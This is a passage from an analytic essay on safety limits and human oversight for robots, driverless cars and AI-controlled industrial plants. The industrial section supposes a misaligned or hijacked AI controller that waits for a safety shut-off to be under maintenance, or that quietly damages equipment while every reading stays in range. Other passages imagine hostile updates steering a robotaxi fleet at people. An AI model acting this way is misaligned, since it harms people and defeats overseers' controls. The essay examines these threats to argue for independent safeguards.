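2. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k.
3. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed all the available energy, so ½μv² = F²/2k. Rearranging gives the highest permitted speed, v = F/√(μk).

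The specification allows a steady force of 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase, and doubles this to 280 newtons for a brief impact from which the person can recoil. It assumes the chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. If a robot's moving parts weigh 20 kilograms and it carries a 5-kilogram load, the specification counts half the moving parts plus the load, so m_R is 15 kilograms and μ is about 10.9. The highest allowed speed is then 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 metres per second, which is less than half of walking pace.

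If the load rises to 15 kilograms, the limit falls to about 0.45 metres per second, so a robot has to slow down when it picks up something heavy. The specification doesn't allow the doubling for the face and skull.

The blow to the chest in this example delivers about 1.6 joules, a tenth of the American Category 2 figure and a fiftieth of the European figure for a drone hitting a head. The drone thresholds are for a rare accident and tolerate some injury. A worker may bump into a collaborative robot several times a week, so its limits are based on the point at which contact starts to hurt. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the pressure at which this happens by pushing a blunt probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 adults until they reported pain. Even for unarmed machines that hit people by accident, the energy that counts as dangerous depends on how often the accident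 happens and how much harm the public will accept.

### A knife in the gripper

The calculation so far assumes that the robot touches the chest with a broad, blunt surface. The specification also limits pressure, to 240 newtons per square centimetre over the breastbone in a brief impact. For a gripper with a flat pad of four square centimetres, the pressure limit permits 960 newtons, so the stricter force limit of 280 newtons applies.

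If the same gripper holds a knife whose tip has an area of one square millimetre (0.01 square centimetres), the pressure limit permits only 2.4 newtons, about the weight of a large apple. The formula then gives a top speed of about 5 millimetres per second, down from 540. Even that speed is too high, because the formula assumes that skin springs back, while a blade cuts it. If the knife kept moving at 5 millimetres per second, it would be a centimetre deep in two seconds.

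Engineers deal with this by shielding the blade, or by using sensors to stop the robot before anyone comes within reach. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide, lists a change of tool among the events that typically trigger a new safety assessment. Reassessing after a tool change works in a factory, where an engineer bolts on the tool and signs a form, but much less well for a robot that picks up whatever its task requires. A kitchen robot could hold a sponge, a pan of hot oil and a carving knife within a minute, with no change in the strength of its motors. Any criterion based on the robot's own force or energy leaves out the danger of what it is holding, just as the drone thresholds leave out explosives.

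ISO (2025) also excludes law enforcement uses, military uses and places open to the public from its part on robot installations. It would not have applied to a police robot or a robot waiter in a restaurant.

### Robots that can fall over

A robot arm bolted to the floor has a safe state, because it stays where it is when the safety system stops it, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 470 joules, some 300 times the energy of the permitted blow to the chest. The risk of falling also makes separation harder, because software has to keep a walking robot balanced without waiting for a person's approval. The dam's gates can stay still until someone approves a change, whereas a walking robot that stopped balancing could fall on someone nearby.

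No finished international safety standard covers industrial robots that balance actively. When a new standard was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, said that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't address factories. Novanta, a component maker in the working group, says development of the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in mid-2028. It has reached committee draft stage and covers only industrial environments.

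China has moved faster. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* calls it the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard specific to humanoids. It also says that China certifies the robot's intelligence, while North American practice is to certify the workspace. If that is right, a buyer can't tell from a certificate of intelligence how hard the robot will hit the floor or a child.

Standards for home robots are further behind than those for factory robots. ISO is revising its 12-year-old requirements for personal care robots, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update sets no limits or test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean institute, argues that this is a problem. There is a case for waiting, since a limit chosen before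 anyone has much experience with humanoids in homes might be badly wrong, but in the meantime each manufacturer chooses its own limit.

### The pledge not to arm robots

If the danger comes from what a robot carries, a rule can forbid the robot from carrying weapons. The criterion then becomes what the cargo was designed to do.

In October 2022 six companies published an open letter promising not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so (Fortune, 2022). Mintz names the companies as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They reasoned that such robots are widely available, work remotely or autonomously, and can reach places where people live and work. The letter, reproduced in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, also warns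 of misuse by untrustworthy people.

The promise binds only the companies that signed it and covers only general-purpose robots. According to ZME Science, the signatories had no objection to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. They also said they would try to keep customers from arming the robots, but had not decided how. A seller has little control over a robot after selling it, and Mintz reports that people in the United States have since sold robots with flamethrowers and have mounted machine guns on robot dogs.

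The companies seem to have concluded that a promise was not enough. Boston Dynamics, along with the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and two industry groups, backed a bill in its home state that would turn much of the pledge into criminal law.

### The Massachusetts bill

The version before the legislature is the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). It would make it a crime knowingly to make, modify, sell, possess or operate a "robotic device" equipped with a weapon. A first offence would carry up to five years in prison. Two definitions do most of the work:

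- A robotic device is one that can move, navigate or fly, and that operates at a distance from its operator "based on commands or in response to sensor data".
- A weapon is any device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person", including firearms, chemical irritants and explosive devices.

The first definition applies whether or not a human is in the loop, so a remote-controlled gun on wheels is as illegal as one that picks its own targets. Here the bill is stricter than separation, which would allow the remote-controlled gun. The bill is more lenient about unarmed robots, because an AI system may control any of them without anyone's approval.

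The second definition closes the gap that the drone thresholds leave open. A 250-gram drone rigged to kill with 50 grams of explosive is a robotic device with a weapon, whatever its weight. A kitchen robot holding a carving knife remains legal because the knife is designed to cut meat. But somebody who tapes the same knife to a robot dog could argue that it is still a kitchen knife. The negotiators in Geneva rejected design purpose for this sort of reason and chose capability instead. Capability would not suit Massachusetts, however, because almost any robot with an arm can injure someone, and a ban on that basis would take ordinary robots out of warehouses. A criminal court can apply a test based on design purpose, but that test misses improvised weapons.

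The bill exempts the US military, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working on military contracts. The state attorney general could also grant waivers for education, entertainment and some research. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They would need a warrant to use a robot wherever an officer would need one, and would have to report all uses quarterly.

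Young notes in *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill* that legislators had filed similar bills in every session since 2017. The House passed the latest one on 20 May 2026 with one vote against. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) shows no further action after it went to a Senate committee the next day. On 23 July, the Senate instead put a similar ban into a large economic development bill that also covers e-bikes, happy hours and cryptocurrency kiosks (Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026)). It then sent that bill back to the House for further consideration.

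The ban appears not to have become law by early December. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported on 17 November that 13 bills were outstanding and that the House majority leader did not expect the legislature to finish them all. Any bill that fails to reach the governor before 5 January 2027 expires, and its supporters must start again.

### Dallas, 2016

On the night of 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then took cover inside a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, the police fixed about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. They drove the robot towards him by remote control and set off the charge, which killed him. It was probably the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

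No energy or force limit would have flagged that robot as a weapon. It moved slowly and was built to save lives, but the explosive held roughly two million joules. Even if the 2022 pledge had existed then and the manufacturer had signed it, it would not have covered the robot, because a bomb-disposal robot is not general-purpose and police already used this one to enforce the law.

The Massachusetts bill would probably forbid a repeat, because the charge was an explosive device that the police had prepared in order to kill, and the bill's emergency exception covers destroying property, not killing people. Police might still try to use the exception by saying that they meant to bring down the wall the gunman was hiding behind.

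Whether the law should forbid it is a harder question. The Dallas police chief said that the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger, and few people have argued that the gunman had to be taken alive at any cost. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a similar bill that both chambers had passed unanimously. According to Mintz, he thought it would restrict beneficial police uses too much. But police who face no risk themselves may resort to killing sooner, and a robot that carries a bomb to a suspect can't accept a surrender unless somebody has planned for one. The bill sets a clear rule, with no exception for the rare cases where such a killing would be justified.

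When Dallas police used a robot to kill a suspect with explosives, they fully met the requirement to keep AI decisions apart from weapons. The robot had no AI, police commanders chose to use it, and a person set off the charge. People who object to the killing object to what the police decided, which a rule about who decides doesn't address.

The opposite case is a bigger problem for the Massachusetts bill. Suppose an AI system controlling a humanoid robot in an office pushes somebody down the stairs. The main ban doesn't apply because the robot carries no weapon. The bill separately forbids using a robot to threaten, harass or restrain people, but only if a person does so "knowingly", and here no person did. Force limits for humanoids might have helped, but a shove within the chest limit can still be fatal at the top of a staircase.

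## Driverless cars and trucks

An electric robotaxi with its sensors and a passenger weighs roughly 2,300 kilograms. At a freeway speed of 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour), it carries ½ × 2,300 × 29², or about 967,000 joules. That is nearly 2,000 times the energy of a 9 mm bullet, and about half the energy in the explosive that Dallas police fixed to their robot. Until November 2026, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, ran robotaxis on American freeways with nobody at the wheel. Its cars still drive in cities, where one moving at 11 metres per second carries about 139,000 joules.

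Any energy limit low enough to cover a pistol would also cover every car on the road. Regulators still let driverless cars operate without human control if there is evidence that they seldom hurt anyone. Driverless cars are the best argument for this safety-record criterion.

### Permits instead of approval

The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation by level, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a driver watches the road, so the human is on the loop. At Level 4, where Waymo operates, the car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. These conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, can include a set of streets, a range of speeds and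 some kinds of weather.

California has the most detailed rules, described in the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to carry the public. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase and write a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the state's utilities commission also regulates robotaxi companies.

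Fifty thousand miles of driving provides little evidence of safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles among human drivers in the cities where Waymo operated. At that rate, 50,000 miles would produce about 0.07 injury crashes. A system five times as dangerous as a human driver would have nearly a 70% chance of finishing the phase without injuring anyone, so the evidence of safety has to come mostly from the safety case.

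Once the cars are in service, federal rules require companies to report crashes. In California, police can send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Local emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The DMV can limit a fleet's size and speed, restrict where and in what weather it operates, or take away the company's permits. In 2023, a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise lost both of its driverless permits, according to the California Assembly.

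### The remote worker

Waymo says its cars can use remote assistance to get more information from a human agent in challenging or uncommon situations, such as when a street may be closed. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that California requires a special permit for remote drivers, who perform the driving task from a distance, but only an ordinary driver's licence for remote assistants, who don't drive.

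A remote assistant is usually neither in the loop nor on it, because the car's software determines when to contact them. If a child runs into the road, the car will brake or fail to brake before the assistant knows about it.

Driverless cars do sometimes have a human in the loop. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights and asked a person to confirm that they could proceed. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked streets. Separation that required this confirmation for every car at every junction would cause similar delays.

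Robotaxis drive empty between fares, with no passenger who could be said to authorise the journey. Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Per million miles, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

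The method comes from Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. For Waymo, they count every injury crash that one of its cars was involved in, whoever was at fault. For people, they take police crash records from the same areas and divide by the miles people drove there. They then make two adjustments:

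- People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human rate to allow for this. Without that correction the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would be 74%.
- Some districts are more dangerous than others, so the researchers give more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drive most.

The comparison has several limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. It leaves out freeways, where a car carries the most energy. It can't yet show whether the cars reduce deaths, because at the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and even a halving of so small a number would be hard to distinguish from chance. It pools every version of the software Waymo has used, so it describes their average rather than the version now on the road. It also compares the cars with all human drivers,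 including drunk ones. That is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis have made a city safer, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat.

### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used a different method. They read the federal reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met this standard, because companies had to report even trivial scrapes. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these more serious crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% below the human rate. Their injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate.

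Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report also takes judgement. The researchers tried to err against Waymo by counting every doubtful case as reportable and by not adjusting the human rate for crashes that people hide from the police.

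The two studies find similar reductions in injuries, 82% and 81%, but this is partly a coincidence because their human benchmarks differ. Waymo's benchmark is two and a half times as high as the IIHS figure, and five times as high in San Francisco (6.71 against 1.27 injury crashes per million miles). The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap, and the weighting towards busy districts probably explains much of the rest. Compared with the lower IIHS benchmark, Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 is a 55% reduction. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the adjustments, though there seems to be a benefit with or without them.

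IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for mileage data. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo's competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues add that a driverless service isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

### The freeway ban

In May 2026 a Waymo passenger posted that the car had driven through the cones of a freeway construction zone and sped away from the police. The passenger wrote that they "felt utterly helpless" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 cars (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). A recall is the federal procedure for correcting a safety defect, and for a robotaxi it can consist of a software update.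 Waymo updated the software and by the end of July was preparing to return to Bay Area freeways.

The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

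Two federal recalls followed, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo issued them because the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The federal filing included no final fix for the freeway problem, Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has given no date for letting them back on freeways, and the ban appears to have still been in force in early December.

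The 82% figure excludes freeways, so none of this contradicts it. But including freeways might not have revealed the danger either. Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, so it would not have counted as an injury crash. Road crews depend on cones to keep cars out, and a car that drives past them endangers the crew even if it hits no one. The DMV was right to act on near misses rather than wait for a death.

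It also didn't call for a person to approve the cars' decisions. It removed the fastest roads from the operating area, and Waymo went back to testing on those roads with trained specialists behind the wheel, the first stage of the permit process.

### California's 10,001-pound line

California used to have a much simpler rule for trucks. It did not let anyone test or operate a driverless vehicle with a gross weight rating of 10,001 pounds (about 4,500 kilograms) or more. The rating is the maker's limit on how much the vehicle may weigh when loaded. California probably took the figure from federal law, which uses it to decide which vehicles in interstate business count as commercial motor vehicles, with their own inspections and driver rules.

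Safety and jobs were both reasons for keeping the line. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the lack of driverless trucks partly to pressure from unions. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Texas had no such line, and the company Aurora began hauling freight there in 2025 with nobody driving.

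The DMV removed the prohibition on 28 April 2026. The same weight threshold now determines which vehicles need extra testing. A heavy vehicle must complete 500,000 miles in each testing phase, ten times as many as a car. Heavy trucks must also stop at highway patrol weigh stations like any other truck.

The line makes some sense as a measure of danger. A truck at the usual American limit of 80,000 pounds (about 36,000 kilograms) has about 15 million joules of kinetic energy at 29 metres per second, 16 times as much as the robotaxi. But the same truck moving through a depot at 5 metres per second has less than half as much as the robotaxi does on a freeway, and the old rule banned the truck in both cases. Like the drone weight limits, though, the line was easy for an inspector to check, in this case from a plate on the door.

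### When reliability can replace approval

The argument for letting driverless cars and trucks run alone starts with how little a human approver could do. At freeway speed, a car travels 43 metres in the second and a half a person might take to react. Nobody could approve each turn of the wheel, so the realistic alternative is a supervisor who watches and intervenes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that this work is monotonous and wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its safety driver had been looking at a phone.

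Requiring a human driver does harm if the machine would injure fewer people. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same miles. With the lower IIHS benchmark, the difference is about 220, which is still a lot of harm to accept in order to keep humans driving.

A car's design can also provide some of the checking that a human would. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that cameras alone are not enough. Other kinds of sensor give the car a way to check what its cameras detect, just as ground radars gave Petrov a way to check the satellite warning.

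This argument is strong for cars but applies poorly to weapons. Driving is so common that there are soon enough injury crashes to estimate a rate and compare it with that of human drivers. The Patriot had 11 engagements in the 2003 war, which is far too few to establish an error rate, and no country can let a system make several million nuclear decisions to learn how reliable it is. Even for cars the reasoning is partly circular, because a machine has to act alone before it can have a record of acting alone. Staged permits limit the risk of letting it do so without a record, but they can't remove it.

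### Nice, 2016

On 14 July 2016 a man drove an ordinary rented 19-tonne truck into the crowd at the Bastille Day fireworks in Nice and killed 86 people. Even if the truck had never been in an accident, the police could not have used that to judge the risk of an attack, because accident figures measure mistakes in normal use.

Waymo's 271 million miles of driving show how often its cars hit people when the driving software is designed to avoid them, but not what the cars would do if a person or an AI system that wanted to hit people took control.

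A robotaxi would have been useless to the attacker in Nice. A passenger chooses the destination but not the path, and the software brakes for pedestrians whatever the passenger wants. Replacing every truck driver with working software of this kind would prevent attacks like the one in Nice, but it would also give whoever controls the software control of every truck.

That concentration is the more serious problem. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, whereas both of Waymo's November recalls applied to every driverless car it had. Those faults were accidental and appeared only around cones and police officers, but a hostile update could make all the cars dangerous at the same moment. At freeway speed, 4,488 robotaxis would together have about 4.3 billion joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of a tonne of TNT, and the software could steer each car towards a person.

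Accident records are unlikely to reveal the risk of a rare attack that kills many people at once. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody corrupts a software update for driverless vehicles and kills 5,000 people. That averages five deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that ten years of crash data would include no such attack.

California's emergency powers would help less than they seem to. An order to clear an area reaches the cars through the manufacturer, so it fails if the attacker has taken over the manufacturer's systems. A recall may arrive through the same channel as the bad update. A separate brake controller that no update can alter would be a better safeguard. Industrial plants use the same principle for their safety systems.

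### Drawing the line around the software

Defenders of driverless cars can reply that the danger in these examples comes from who or what makes the decisions, so the rule should apply to the decision system rather than the machine. Software that can only drive has no plans and no motive to kill a crowd. A general-purpose AI might book a ride, as a passenger does, but it would have no access to the steering. Aguirre's "Tool AI" proposal would not restrict robotaxis, for the same reason.

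The reply is persuasive as long as driving software stays narrow, but developers have begun to use general models to build it. In 2024 Waymo researchers published EMMA, an experimental model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini that turned camera images directly into a planned path. In December 2025 the company described a component of its driving system, trained with Gemini's help, that interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. The resulting software still does one job, which makes it very different from a chatbot driving a car. But a rule that exempted "narrow" systems would have to say whether the exemption covers a general model adapted to a single task. A better rule would specify which commands the software accepts and who can change the software.

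Human approval could be restored at the second of these. Nobody can approve a lane change in time, but a new version of the software can wait a week for review. Waymo already assesses each release against its own safety criteria before putting it on the road. A regulator could require named people to authorise every update, using test results from outside the team that wrote it. This would apply separation to software updates rather than to driving, and it would be worth having only if those people had the time and courage to refuse.

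People can also cause trouble with narrow software that is working correctly. In 2025 a San Francisco programmer, as a prank, got about fifty people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. Every car drove properly, but together they blocked the street. An AI system with a few thousand customer accounts could block the street outside a hospital the same way, without controlling any car's brakes or steering.

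## Safety systems and AI control in industrial plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long kept the system that runs a process apart from the system that stops it. A separate brake controller would provide the same separation in a fleet of robotaxis. Unlike the people who wrote the rules for drones and trucks, plant engineers judge danger by the consequences of a failure, such as a particular valve opening at the wrong time. A valve on a chlorine tank may take less force to move than a conveyor belt, but it gets far more protection because a leak could kill people in the next street.

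### Keeping the shut-off apart from the controller

The international standard IEC 61511 sets out how process plants should do this. A tank that a pipeline fills with petrol shows the procedure.

1. Hazard analysis: engineers and operators go through the plant's drawings and ask what would happen if each flow, level, temperature or pressure were too high or too low. If the tank overfills, petrol spills, evaporates and may explode.
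2. Basic control system: an ordinary controller reads a level gauge and closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full. The team assumes that it will sometimes fail.
3. Safety instrumented system: a second sensor near the top of the tank, with its own logic unit and its own valve, cuts off the flow if the petrol rises too far. It has no other job.
4. Safety integrity level: the team calculates how reliable the second system has to be and gives it a level from 1 to 4.

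The standard requires the safety system to be independent enough that a fault in the basic controller can't disable it. Most plants achieve this with separate hardware.

The team finds the level by working backwards from the accident. Suppose the basic controller fails to stop the flow once in ten years. An alarm then sounds, and an operator has time to close a valve by hand. Engineers commonly assume the operator will fail one time in ten, so without a safety system the tank would overflow about once a century. If the company will accept one overflow in 10,000 years, the safety system may fail no more than once in every hundred times the plant needs it.

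| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A limit of 0.01 therefore calls for level 2.

### The failure formula

A safety shut-off can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because the plant rarely needs it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and only a test or a real emergency will reveal it.

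If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that the shut-off has failed by time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt when λt is small. If T is the interval between tests, this probability rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. The average probability of failure on demand is half that final value, or λT/2.

Suppose the petrol tank's shut-off has a dangerous undetected failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the company tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours). Its average probability of failing when needed is then (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2, or about 0.009, which falls within level 2. With the other protections, the tank should overflow about once in 11,400 years.

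The formula assumes that faults are random, that every test finds them, and that they are unrelated to the emergencies that require the shut-off. It does not cover mistakes in design or maintenance. At the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, a level gauge stuck in December 2005 and petrol kept flowing into a full tank. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The resulting explosion injured more than 40 people. IEC 61511 addresses such mistakes through reviews and procedures, because failure rates for worn parts would not predict them.

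An AI controller may err systematically, making the same mistake whenever certain conditions arise. The figure of one control failure in ten years also comes from experience with conventional controllers and may not hold for an AI. If an AI failed once a year instead, the tank would overflow about once in 1,140 years, even with an equally reliable shut-off.

The other is that a misaligned or hijacked controller might cause emergencies on purpose. Suppose it tried to overfill the tank every night. At this failure rate, the shut-off would last 57 years on average, and the tank would overflow within days of the shut-off failing. Staff would notice the nightly shutdowns long before then. But a subtler controller could wait until a technician had taken the shut-off out of service for maintenance. It could also do harm that the hazard analysis didn't cover, such as running a pump in a way that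 slowly cracks a pipe while every reading stays within its limits.

Even so, a well-chosen shut-off is a good defence against a hostile controller, because the valve closes at the same level of petrol whatever the controller is trying to do. The formula can't quantify that protection. Hackers have also attacked safety controllers, so the separation has to cover the connections that engineers use to reprogram those controllers.

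### Google's cooling system

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Staff vetted the recommendations and carried them out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced a version that controlled the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, this system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and chooses the combination that should use the least energy within its safety constraints. The AI, which runs in the cloud, checks its choice against limits the operators have set. The data centre's local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a constraint, the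 system switches to a neutral state. Staff are now on the loop, supervising the system and able to return to conventional automatic rules at any time.

The operators prompted the change by telling the developers that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asking whether the AI could achieve similar savings without their involvement. At one decision every five minutes, a person would have to approve 288 sets of instructions a day. Gamble and Gao don't report how often staff rejected a recommendation, so it is hard to know how much safety the old check provided.

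When direct control began, each unit of cooling took 12% less energy than it had historically. Nine months later, it took about 30% less, an improvement Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. Direct control clearly saved labour, but these figures don't show that removing people saved energy. DeepMind had reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from its 2016 recommendations, though in a different test, and the 2018 system worked within deliberately narrow limits that gave up some savings for safety.

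Google's decision was reasonable given the possible consequences. If the AI cools a hall too little, servers overheat and shut down, which is expensive but seldom dangerous, and conventional controls can take over. The plan to expand the limits as the technology matures is more worrying, because widening a limit can matter more than any single pump setting.

Similar systems have since appeared outside Google. Gao co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial facilities. In 2022 researchers from Google and DeepMind reported trials with the equipment maker Trane at two other sites, where AI control saved about 9% and 13% of cooling energy.

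### Official advice for plant operators

In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as dams, water treatment and traffic lights. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The firmest advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions by itself and can invent plausible but false information.

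Language models have improved considerably since then, so the argument that they are unreliable has weakened. The agencies also warn that it is difficult to trace how a model reached a decision. That objection has weakened less, because engineers must show in advance what a safety system will do. For example, a technician can test in an afternoon whether a level switch closes the valve at the set height.

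The paper defines AI so broadly that the term includes some conventional safety instrumented systems, which make automatic decisions by fixed logic. A rule against AI making safety decisions would therefore ban the automatic shut-off on a petrol tank, unless the rule applied only to learned models.

The agencies' advice is to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they do not forbid it. Where AI changes the control logic, they want safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to trigger human intervention. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want staff trained to check AI output by other means, including their own senses, and to keep the manual skills they would need if the AI failed. An operator who can hear that a generator is running badly has some protection against automation bias.

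CISA and its partners also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant. They recommend one-way transfer where data passes to a business network. The strictest version uses a data diode, which has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can physically return. A model could read a dam's gauges through such a link but could not move the gates.

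This separation is built into the wiring, which makes it easier to inspect than a promise that a person will approve each command. But it can't stop an operator from acting on bad advice from the AI. It also rules out a system like Google's, in which a distant AI sends instructions back to the plant, though operators can still build one because the guidance is voluntary.

### Critical infrastructure in the EU AI Act

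The EU's AI Act is binding, but it requires less separation. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's preamble, says this is because failure could endanger lives on a large scale and seriously disrupt society and the economy.

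High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements that include accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The Act's oversight rules require people who can understand, override and stop the system, and a human on the loop can satisfy these rules.

In July 2026 the EU changed the definition of a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the old wording was unclear and could have classed more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. The amended text, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of such things as performance optimisation and convenience. The amended text's next paragraph overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The override is right to take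 priority, because a boiler controller sold to save energy can still cause an explosion if it fails.

The rule for infrastructure is harder to apply, because the preamble describes its safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". An emergency button fits that description, but an AI system that runs a waterworks all day does not. The rule might therefore cover an AI pressure alarm and miss the AI that sets the pressure. The new paragraph about dangerous failures could close this gap, but the official guidelines appeared in draft in May 2026, before the amendments became law.

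That draft is narrow in other ways. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the infrastructure rule applies only if the state has designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software controlling the same kind of pump can therefore be high-risk in one town and not in the next. Chemical plants aren't on the infrastructure list, though the Act's rules for regulated products could cover an AI component in their pressure equipment.

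The European Commission's draft *Critical Infrastructure* gives AI that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic as an example of a high-risk system. AI that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance is not high-risk, because separate safety systems keep working without it. Like IEC 61511, this distinction gives companies a reason to keep an independent shut-off.

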